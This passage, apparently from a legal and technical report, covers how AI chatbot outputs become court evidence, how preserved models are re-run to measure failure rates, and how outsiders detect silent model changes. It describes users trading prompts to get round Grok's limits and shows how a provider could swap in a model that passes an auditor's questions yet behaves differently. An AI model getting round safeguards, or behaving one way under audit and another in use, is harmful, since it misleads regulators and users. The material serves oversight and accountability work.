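Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that an item is what the party claims. For a screenshot, the person who typed the prompt can testify that they took it. For an automated test, a witness can describe the software and show that it produces an accurate result, meaning that it saved the chatbot's output correctly, even though the advice in that output may be dangerously wrong.

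Two rules added in December 2017 let a party replace that witness with a written certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as the log of a script that sent 500 requests. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, usually with a hash to verify the copy. In the case of the woman in Ohio, a technician could copy the conversation from her phone, certify that the hashes of the original and the copy match, and perhaps never appear in court. The party must give the provider advance notice and a fair chance to object.

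A judge who admits a captured output as evidence has decided only that a jury could find it genuine. The provider can still argue that the user edited the page before saving it. The companies in the Amsterdam case did not argue this.

### Contrived prompts and hidden failures

Providers more often criticize how a tester obtained a capture than deny that it is real. The New York Times attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles, typically after a prompt that contained the opening of the article. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts with deceptive prompts. OpenAI argued that normal people do not use ChatGPT this way.

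How much this objection matters depends on what the claimant has to prove. An artificial prompt is a fair test of whether the model can reproduce an article at all, because the prompt does not supply the paragraphs that follow. To show that readers use ChatGPT instead of paying for a subscription, the newspaper needs evidence of what readers do, which is why it fought so hard for the output logs. The judge let the main copyright claims proceed in April 2025 without deciding how much weight the examples deserve.

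SpaceX Super Intelligence has made a similar argument about Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes its statement that it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The public requests make this hard to accept for the Grok account on X, because AI Forensics found that simple instructions worked without any circumvention. Virginia also alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to respond. A provider can hardly dismiss a prompt as an eccentric test once it is widely known.

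OpenAI's figure of tens of thousands of attempts raises another issue, because a claimant who tries a thousand prompts can choose to show the court only the three that worked. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors suing over the use of their books attached ChatGPT's summaries and the prompts that produced them. OpenAI asked for the account settings and for the tests that did not support the authors' claims. In June 2024 a magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce both, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry Picking* (2024). In August District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order on the unsuccessful tests, according to McGuireWoods (2024). She treated the lawyers' prompts as opinion work product, meaning material that reveals how lawyers think about a case. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024)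 quotes her as saying that such material "is virtually undiscoverable".

The ruling makes sense for a claim that an output occurred, because 997 failures do not disprove three successes. It would be unfair if the authors used the same tests to show how often ChatGPT summarised their books. But to prove a rate they would normally need an expert witness, and Rule 26 requires experts to disclose the data they considered. OpenAI could also count the attempts itself if it knew which accounts the lawyers had used and still had the logs. English patent courts have been stricter, and since *Electrolux v Black & Decker* (1996) they have generally required any party that relies on an experiment to disclose the trial runs leading up to it.

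A regulator has less reason to keep its failed attempts secret. If it publishes the number of attempts with the results, the provider cannot accuse it of hiding the failures, and readers can see whether a fault appears in half of all attempts or one in a thousand.

### Findings version by version in Getty Images v Stability AI

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice had to judge several versions of one product. Getty, a stock-photo company, complained that the image generator Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with Getty Images and iStock watermarks, which are registered trade marks. Its claim covered four groups of models that Stability AI had released: v1.x, v2.x, SD XL and v1.6.

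The judge assessed infringement as of each model's release date. According to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, Stability called this "undisciplined" and wanted her to use the date each watermark appeared, but she considered release dates "the only sensible approach" in such unusual circumstances. A court can manage release dates for a handful of numbered models, but it would need the version log to do the same for a chatbot whose prompt and filters change every few days.

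Stability also objected that Getty had used "contrived" prompts to produce the watermarks, and argued that Getty had to show they appeared in ordinary use. The judge agreed to decide first whether any user in the UK had ever been shown a watermark. She concluded that some had with v1.x and v2.x, but she found no evidence that any UK user had generated one with SD XL or v1.6, so Getty's trade-mark claim failed for those models. Getty's own experiments could not supply that evidence. One dated capture from an ordinary UK user of SD XL might at least have met this first requirement for that model.

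Where there was evidence, she examined individual images. She found infringement in some iStock watermarks from v1.x, but only for users who reached the model through Stability's own services. For the Getty Images mark, she found just one infringing example, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025). She could not determine how many similar images people had generated, and Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the infringement as limited and historic. Stability could not blame the person who wrote the prompt. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes her finding that users who follow the terms of use do not control the model's output merely by writing a prompt.

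### Working back from an output to its cause

A reliable capture proves that the product gave a certain output to a certain account at a certain time. It rarely shows which layer of the product was responsible, even when there are thousands of captures from before and after a change. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. On 14 January X announced its block on undressing real people, so that measure can hardly explain the whole fall. The filters of 4 January may have contributed, and so may the limit to paying users, which changed who was making requests. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. Some users may also have lost interest. A collection of images also omits the requests that Grok refused, and AI Forensics published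 no refusal rate.

The content of outputs can hint at how a product was changed. Conger and colleagues found that after the January block, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. That pattern would fit a filter or instruction aimed at particular garments better than a model trained to respect consent, but an outsider cannot tell from the pictures whether it was a filter or an instruction.

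Virginia's complaint combines outputs with evidence about one of the layers, the system prompt. It quotes prompts the company had published, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. If those instructions were in use when Grok made the images, they may help explain the result. They may also have made no difference, because a model with weak training and no effective filter could have produced the same images without them. Someone would have to run the same version of Grok with and without the instructions to find out.

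## Running a preserved model again: what can and cannot be reproduced

Even with a snapshot of Grok from early January 2026, an expert probably could not regenerate the specific images Grok produced that month, because an unaltered model often responds differently to the same request. Exact reproduction, which means getting the identical output from the same input and system state, is rarely possible for a commercial chatbot. If the snapshot is complete enough, an expert can usually achieve statistical reproduction by showing that a kind of output recurs at a measured rate over many runs.

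### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. Suppose a user asks W8, the model in the blood-pressure example, whether to double her dose, and the first token has a 2% probability of being "Yes" and a 98% probability of being "No". About one user in fifty will get an answer that starts with "Yes", and the rest of the answer will usually agree with that first word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of just 20 tokens.

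A tester can repeat the software's random draws by fixing the seed, the number that determines the sequence its random number generator produces. The tester can also set the temperature, which controls how random the software's choices are, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. Either step should in theory make the answers identical, but in practice they still vary because of rounding.

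Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of additions for each token, and the chips split long sums into pieces, so the result depends slightly on how they split them.

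Whether a preserved model repeats an answer depends partly on what other people are asking it at the same time. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch because this is cheaper, and it splits the sums differently for small and large batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. It points out that a chip can repeat the same large multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server would also repeat its answers if the same requests arrived together, but users can't control what others send.

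In September 2025 the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the operations that add up long sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

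Rounding can change a word only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. The researchers tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (the chips that run most AI models), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

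The effect was largest for models that reason at length before they answer. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one such model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems. The length of its answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The accuracy of two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Switching to more precise 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation on these problems, though small differences remained on other tests.

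Rounding also matters when sampling is switched on, as it normally is in a chatbot. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the token probabilities of four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Rounding noticeably changed probabilities that were between 0.1 and 0.9, but had much less effect on those close to 0 or 1. If W8 is almost certain to refuse a request, an expert can probably run it on different chips without changing the result much. But if it refuses about half the time, the expert should test more than one type of chip before relying on a precise rate.

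### The conditions for an identical answer

To get an identical answer, a tester needs the same weights, complete input, sampling settings and seed, and the same software version on the same type of chip. The batch must also be the same, unless the tester uses arithmetic that does not depend on it. Recreating a deleted model by retraining it is even harder. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) explains that the result depends on the data, code, random numbers, software and hardware, and that even careful engineers can generally guarantee an exact repeat only on a single platform and software release.

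Batch-independent arithmetic is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after some tuning, which is still about 60% longer than with ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a free program for running models, added the method to their software that same month. Anyone who runs an open model on their own chips can use it.

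Commercial services generally don't offer exact reproduction. Hydari and Iqbal note that when a provider manages the servers, setting a random seed usually doesn't remove the variation from batching, rounding and routing. Most customers don't need identical wording, so a provider has little reason to slow its whole service to guarantee it.

This method would also help an investigator less than the 1,000 identical answers suggest. If the provider ran W8 with ordinary arithmetic in March and an expert reruns it with batch-independent arithmetic in December, the December answers will match each other but may not match the March answer. To recreate the March answer, the expert would need its seed and the batch size at every step, and a provider has little everyday reason to store either.

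With a snapshot, the expert can check a captured answer without waiting for the model to generate it again. The expert gives W8 the user's conversation, followed by the captured answer, and records the probability W8 assigns to each token of the answer. If every token is plausible, W8 could have generated the answer. If any token has a probability of practically zero, the user may have altered the text, or the restored system may differ from the original. The expert can run the same check on the older model, W7. If the whole answer is a thousand times more probable under W8 than under W7, that suggests W8 generated it, which is useful when the provider assigned requests to the two models at random and stored no version label. This isn't proof, because an instruction missing from the restored input could also change the probabilities.

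### Measuring how often an output appears

Let p be the probability that a single run produces the output in question. The chance that one run does not produce it is 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose W8 gives the dangerous advice once in 200 runs on average, so p is 0.005. A tester who tries 20 times has a chance of only about 10% of seeing it. After 200 tries the chance is 63%. For a 95% chance, the tester needs:

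n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598 runs

A tester who has seen no failures can turn the calculation round and work out the highest failure rate still compatible with that result. At the usual 95% confidence level it is:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. If a product failed that often and many testers each ran it 20 times, about one tester in twenty would see no failures.

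| Runs, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that repeats a complainant's prompt once and gets a refusal has therefore shown only that the product does not always comply with it. If the fault appears once in 200 runs, a single test will almost always miss it. The companies in the Amsterdam case relied on such refusals, and the judgment does not record how often they repeated each prompt. If the product has changed since the complaint, the company would have to run the prompt several hundred times on the snapshot from that date and report every result.

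A complainant's record of an output does not show how often the model produces it, even if she saw it on her first try. If 100 million people each ask a chatbot one health question in a week, a bad answer that appears once in a million requests will reach about 100 of them.

An expert can use the same method to find a cause. Suppose the expert runs W7 and W8 with the same system prompt, filter and question, 600 times each. W8 gives the dangerous advice 12 times and W7 never does. If both models were equally likely to give it, the chance that all 12 bad answers would come from W8 would be (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Since only the weights differed, the change in weights very probably caused the increase. W7 may still give the advice occasionally, at a rate of up to 0.5%.

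These formulas assume the runs are independent and p stays the same. Testers can easily break both assumptions. If they use one seed and batch-independent arithmetic, they will get the same answer 600 times, which is no more informative than getting it once. If they repeat the question in the same conversation, the model can see its earlier refusal and will tend to repeat it. Some services reuse stored answers or restrict an account after several flagged requests. To avoid these problems, the tester should start a new conversation with a new seed each time and switch off stored answers and memory. On a live product, the provider may also change something during the test.

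A measured rate also applies only to the requests the tester used, so a rate for the complainant's exact words may not hold for a paraphrase. If the investigator wants to know how often ordinary users got the dangerous advice, drawing 600 different questions at random from the output log is better than sending one question 600 times. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with the resources do many runs with sampling switched on and report the average with its margin of error. They warn that 16-bit arithmetic and small sets of questions require more runs.

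### What an expert has to restore besides the weights

A snapshot of the whole system state contains the provider's components, but an answer also depends on what the user and the outside world supplied. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving or replaying the exact input the model received, including retrieved documents, memory, the list of available tools and the policies in force.

| What influenced the answer | If someone saved it | If nobody did |
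|---|---|---|
| System prompt, filters, router and access rules | Load the version live at that minute | Test each plausible version separately |
| Conversation and attached files | Take them from the user's export or the output log | Test a shorter request, which may behave differently |
| Stored memory about the user | Insert the text that the model received that day | Test with no memory and with several likely ones |
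| Live search results | Replay the saved pages | Look for archived copies; a new search finds today's web |
| Another company's service, since retired | Replay its recorded replies | Build a substitute, which the other side can dispute |
| Date and time | Set the test system's clock | Use the time on the capture |
| Number format, server software and chip type | Use the same ones | Test several and report the differences |

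Like past search results, a user's stored memory and the outside services a chatbot relied on are often impossible to recover. Stored memory changes as the user keeps chatting, and the user may have deleted it. If the chatbot queried a drug database whose owner has since closed it, neither the provider nor a court can restore the service, although recorded replies may survive.

Even recorded tool replies are of limited use for an agent, a system in which the model decides which tools to use and acts on the results. Suppose that on 3 March the model searched for "maximum dose" and the provider saved the page it found. In a re-run the model may search for "missed dose" instead, and the provider has no saved page for that query. The expert can avoid this problem by replaying the recorded steps up to the moment before the harmful action and then letting the model choose its next step 600 times.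 That measures how likely the harmful action was at that point, but not how likely the agent was to get there.

The expert then needs to check that the restored system behaves like the original. If engineers saved a set of test answers when they took the snapshot, the expert can send the same requests and compare rates, such as the refusal rate. Otherwise, the expert can compare against a sample of logged conversations from the same day. If the product refused 30% of the logged requests and the restored version refuses 60%, something is missing or different, and the expert should find it before drawing conclusions about the complaint. A missing filter is especially serious because it would make the old product look more dangerous than it was.

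### Who should run the test

Running the model on the provider's own premises gives the closest match to the original, because the provider already has the right chips and software. It also keeps the provider's trade secrets in-house. But the provider's engineers control the machines, and they could load a different version or make a mistake. In the New York Times case, OpenAI gave the newspapers' experts dedicated virtual machines for searching its training data, and in November 2024 it erased search results stored on one of them. The newspapers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI attributed the loss to a configuration change the newspapers had requested.

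Having a neutral expert run the model avoids most of that dependence. US federal courts can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert has to move the weights to a secure system and rebuild the software around them, which is slow. The provider can also blame an unwelcome result on the rebuilding. The computing is cheap by the standards of litigation. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier for a model with one trillion weights, a full day costs $1,800.

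A public testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, has specialised staff and has tested unreleased models. In the EU, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. Public bodies could store snapshots from many companies and use the same methods in every case. However, some depend on providers' voluntary cooperation and may not want to risk losing it by giving evidence against them. A private claimant also usually has no right to these bodies' help.

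In most cases, the best arrangement is probably to run the test on the provider's machines under an outside expert's control. The expert checks the hash of every file against the deposited version log, brings requests that the provider has not seen, and takes away a complete record of the answers. Transferring the model to an outside body makes more sense when the provider has already lost or misdescribed evidence, or may go out of business before the case ends.

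### Whether an American court will admit the results

Suppose the user in Ohio wants to show a federal jury the 12 bad answers from W8. Rule 901(b)(9), which covers automated tests, calls for evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". Her expert would explain how the test loaded W8, sent the questions and saved the answers, and could point to the matching hash. She has to offer some evidence that the computer was working properly, which English courts have long presumed, but the threshold is as low as it is for a screenshot.

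The expert's conclusion that W8 gave such advice about 2% of the time must meet Rule 702, which is stricter. The judge has to find it more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. American courts also generally require that an experiment recreating an event be run under conditions substantially similar to the original ones. The provider will therefore object to everything the expert could not restore. That objection is much weaker if the expert ran the test with several versions of the missing memory and the rate stayed near 2%.

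Proposed Rule 707 addresses AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, wants such output to meet the same standards as expert testimony. Its revised draft of May 2026 would ordinarily require the party to call an expert, and would let judges accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

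Draft Rule 707 would rarely govern a re-run itself, because W8's advice is the conduct in dispute and nobody is asking the jury to believe it. An expert will also normally present the results, so Rule 702 already applies. Rule 707 could matter if a party used a second AI model to label thousands of outputs, as researchers did with Grok's images, and called no witness to explain how well that model worked.

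According to the draft's explanatory note, judges would usually consider what records the AI system keeps and deletes, "whether the output can be reproduced or audited", and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. The note does not define "reproduced". If judges took it to mean producing an identical output, most commercial AI services would fail the test. Judging reproducibility by a measured error rate seems closer to the committee's purpose, because the note also accepts validation studies that show a low error rate.

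The draft note adds that evidence that satisfies Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but not the other way round. Some lawyers would abolish Rule 901(b)(9) because they think its wording confuses whether evidence is genuine with whether it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, reports a warning in an October 2025 memo to the committee that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

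Rule 707 is still a proposal. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, and that the comment period ended on 16 February 2026. At its meeting on 7 May, the committee declined to advance the rule and decided to consult technology experts in the autumn. The revised text would need another round of public comment.

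The committee scheduled a symposium for October, and its meeting in Boston was due on the 15th, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Beforehand, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of companies and defence lawyers, suggested in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee also consider whether a party can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, so even if officials revive the project, any federal trial over Grok's January images will probably take place under the existing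 rules.

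## Repeated testing from outside, and what auditing theory says about a model that can be changed

Running an old model again requires a snapshot, which only the provider of a commercial chatbot can make. Outsiders can still send the live product the same requests every day and look for a shift in the answers. This method, called change detection, can date a change that the provider never announced, and an investigator can compare that date with the version log.

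### Comparing answers from two dates

Even an unaltered model varies its answers, so a tester has to compare many answers from one date with many from another. Suppose an investigator asks a chatbot the same question 100 times on 1 March and 100 times on 1 April, and gets 30 refusals in March and 50 in April. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the investigator uses a computer to split all 200 answers at random into two groups of 100, count the refusals in each, and repeat this 10,000 times. About 60 of the splits will produce a difference of 20 or more, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. This method, called a permutation test, requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

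Frequent testing produces false alarms. A monitor that runs every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5% significance level it would raise about 438 false alarms even if nothing changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for the unknown moment when the distribution of results changes. A stricter alarm rule produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change, which leaves an investigator less certain of when the change happened.

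In the best-known early comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially over several months. Accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour all shifted, according to Leshin, Shah and colleagues in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). But OpenAI had openly labelled the models as different versions, and the comparison took thousands of queries. A later project spent $5 a day running a standard test on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days.

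### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be cheap enough to run every hour, to check whether a model has changed while keeping the same name. The researchers send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Along with that token, some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. These contain much more information than the token itself, which shows only which candidate was chosen.

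The numbers fluctuate from one request to the next because of rounding, so the researchers average them. If a₁ is the average log-probability of the first token in one period, b₁ its average in another, and n the number of tokens, the difference between the periods is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

A permutation test then shows how often chance alone would make S that large.

The researchers altered five small open models in 290 ways, by training them further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92 and often detected a single step of further training. A method that compares answers to algebra questions scored 0.88. Running it hourly would cost $332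 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 14 cents for log-probability tracking.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider's address) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms, so they may have missed smaller changes.

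No provider confirmed any of the 37. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A regulator with the power to demand information could require these companies to answer.

The method also depends on providers returning log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned them. Providers can restrict access further. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though it still accepted them on its own service.

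### Watching for broken ties

B3IT, a method from February 2026, needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest next word, and send them at a temperature of zero or close to it. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the higher-scoring token wins with probability:

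1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect on a prompt where the top scores are tied and nearly impossible to detect on one where a single token scores clearly highest.

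The tester can find ties simply by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The monitor then sends five tied prompts three times each per check. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time, so relying on a single prompt would raise many false alarms. Averaging over five prompts reduces them, and when the researchers tested live services, they counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days.

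In controlled tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. On live services, the researchers found usable ties on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they had excluded expensive models, so this figure may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots. The method failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

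In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public changelog. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which runs open models for developers, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. This is better confirmation than log-probability tracking has, though only one of the eight changes was confirmed. A prompt that is tied for one model is rarely tied for another, so the tester has to find tied prompts before the change and search for new ones after it.

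### Fingerprints from fixed prompts

Leshin and colleagues use the same prompts for every model. Their monitor sends 800 short requests and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. The monitor uses a permutation test to compare this "fingerprint" with an earlier one, and adds up the evidence over successive fingerprints before reporting a change.

The researchers tested five kinds of change on a model they controlled: a different model family, a newer version, different server software, a less precise number format and a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor detected the first four at the next fingerprint, but the temperature change took 18. Since the researchers took one fingerprint an hour, the monitor would have dated that change about 18 hours late. Five trials are too few to estimate a detection rate.

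One alarm on a live service, in December 2025, led the provider, Parasail, to confirm that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. An investigator who assumed the alarm meant a new model would have been wrong. In November, the monitor had raised an alarm at nearly every fingerprint of a model hosted by DeepInfra, while the same model was completely stable on its developer's own service. When an endpoint varies this often, the date of any one change means little.

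| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Fixed-prompt fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Log-probabilities of the next token | First word of the answer | Text of the answer |
| Requests per check | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Accuracy in controlled tests | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.90 | Found all five changes, one of them late |
| Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 | Not reported |

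The two AUC scores come from different sets of altered models. When Chauvin and colleagues ran both methods on the same set, log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate.

### Changes to prompts and filters

A new system prompt usually changes the probability of the next word, so all three methods should in principle detect it. But the researchers did not test this, because their controlled changes were only to the weights, the server software or the sampling settings.

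Where the monitor connects matters more. All three methods test the developer interface (API), not the consumer apps. Chauvin and colleagues motivate their work with three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. A monitor on xAI's API would probably have missed all three, because the API does not include X's system prompt.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of AI systems through the API and on the chat websites. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems by both routes, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API. Neither adding publicly circulated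 system prompts nor changing the sampling settings reliably closed the gap. The researchers could not confirm that both routes used the same weights, so they do not attribute the gap to any one layer. They also released a tool that sends requests through the websites, the better route for an investigator interested in what consumers see.

Filters are harder to monitor because the letter "x" will not trigger one. A provider could tighten its biology filter without moving the first-token probabilities at all. The tester needs requests close to the filter's limits and a record of what happened to each. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this:

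D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, that the old version gives for request x, and g₂(x) is the type that the new version gives. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests before and after an update, and 30 change from an answer to a refusal while 10 change the other way. Those 40 changes make D 20%, although refusals rose by only 10 points. A chatbot can also answer a request once and refuse it the next time by chance, so the tester should calculate D for two runs on the same day and compare it with D across the update. D cannot detect a change from one harmful answer to another.

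Records of real use cover whatever requests people make, but a change in them can come from the users rather than the model. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports a test of monitors on an AI scribe, which drafts notes for doctors. In a rheumatology department, the monitors detected a known model update from how doctors edited the drafts. After the update, doctors less often restructured the notes or cut unnecessary material. But they might also have edited less because they had come to trust the scribe too much, an ambiguity that testing with fixed requests avoids.

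In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine model providers and found that six have terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent evaluation. They propose legal protection for testing in the public interest. They also found that none of the nine published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

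### What the date of a change can prove

When a tester detects a change, the result applies only to the route, region and account they used. In the Paris example, a monitor with a single account outside the trial would have dated the switch to weights W8 four hours late. The trial covered half of EU accounts, so a monitor with ten EU accounts would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing the trial.

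If the monitor finds a shift on a day when the version log has no entry, the investigator can ask the provider to explain it. But the monitor can't show how the product behaved before the change unless someone measured that behavior at the time. For example, a year of records of the next word after the letter "x" doesn't show what the product said about doses of blood-pressure medicine. A regulator that expects to need such evidence should also send some realistic health questions on the same schedule and save the answers.

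### When an audit result survives a new model

An audit measures the system as it is at the time of the test. The provider can change the product the next day, and the regulator wants to know whether the result still holds. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) states this as a mathematical problem for models that answer yes or no, such as one that approves loans. The auditor estimates a value μ, for example the difference between men's and women's approval rates.

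The auditor sends a set of questions, S, to the company's model, h. Afterwards the company may replace h with another model, h′, as long as h′ gives the same answers to the questions in S. If it did not, the auditor could discover the switch by asking them again. Let H be the class of models the company could use and μ̂ the auditor's estimate. The audit is manipulation-proof within a margin ε if:

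|μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every h′ in H that agrees with h on S

In other words, every model consistent with the answers already given has nearly the same audited value.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 possible applicants, 500 men and 500 women. The auditor picks 250 of each at random, and the model approves 150 men and 150 women. The estimated gap in approval rates is zero, which is probably close to the truth that day. The bank then installs a model that gives the same answers for those 500 applicants, approves the other 250 men and refuses the other 250 women. The new model approves 80% of men and 30% of women, but an auditor who retested the same 500 applicants would get the same answers as before.

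The result is very different if the auditor knows that the bank can only use a single income cutoff and approve everyone above it. The auditor can find the cutoff by repeatedly asking about the applicant in the middle of the remaining income range, which halves the range each time. If all 1,000 incomes differ, ten questions are enough. Every cutoff that fits those ten answers produces the same 1,000 decisions, so the gap cannot change.

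Yan and Zhang found the best questioning strategy for the general case, but it takes too much computation to use, so they also offer a more practical randomised one. They assume that the auditor knows H and the population of applicants, that the company does not contradict its earlier answers, and that the auditor sees the same model as customers.

### Models flexible enough to fit any data

The ten questions worked because a single cutoff is such a simple rule. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered the opposite extreme, a class of models that can produce any pattern of answers. They proved that no choice of questions then protects the auditor better than random sampling. The gap after the audit can lie anywhere in a range of this width:

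2 − (share of men asked about + share of women asked about)

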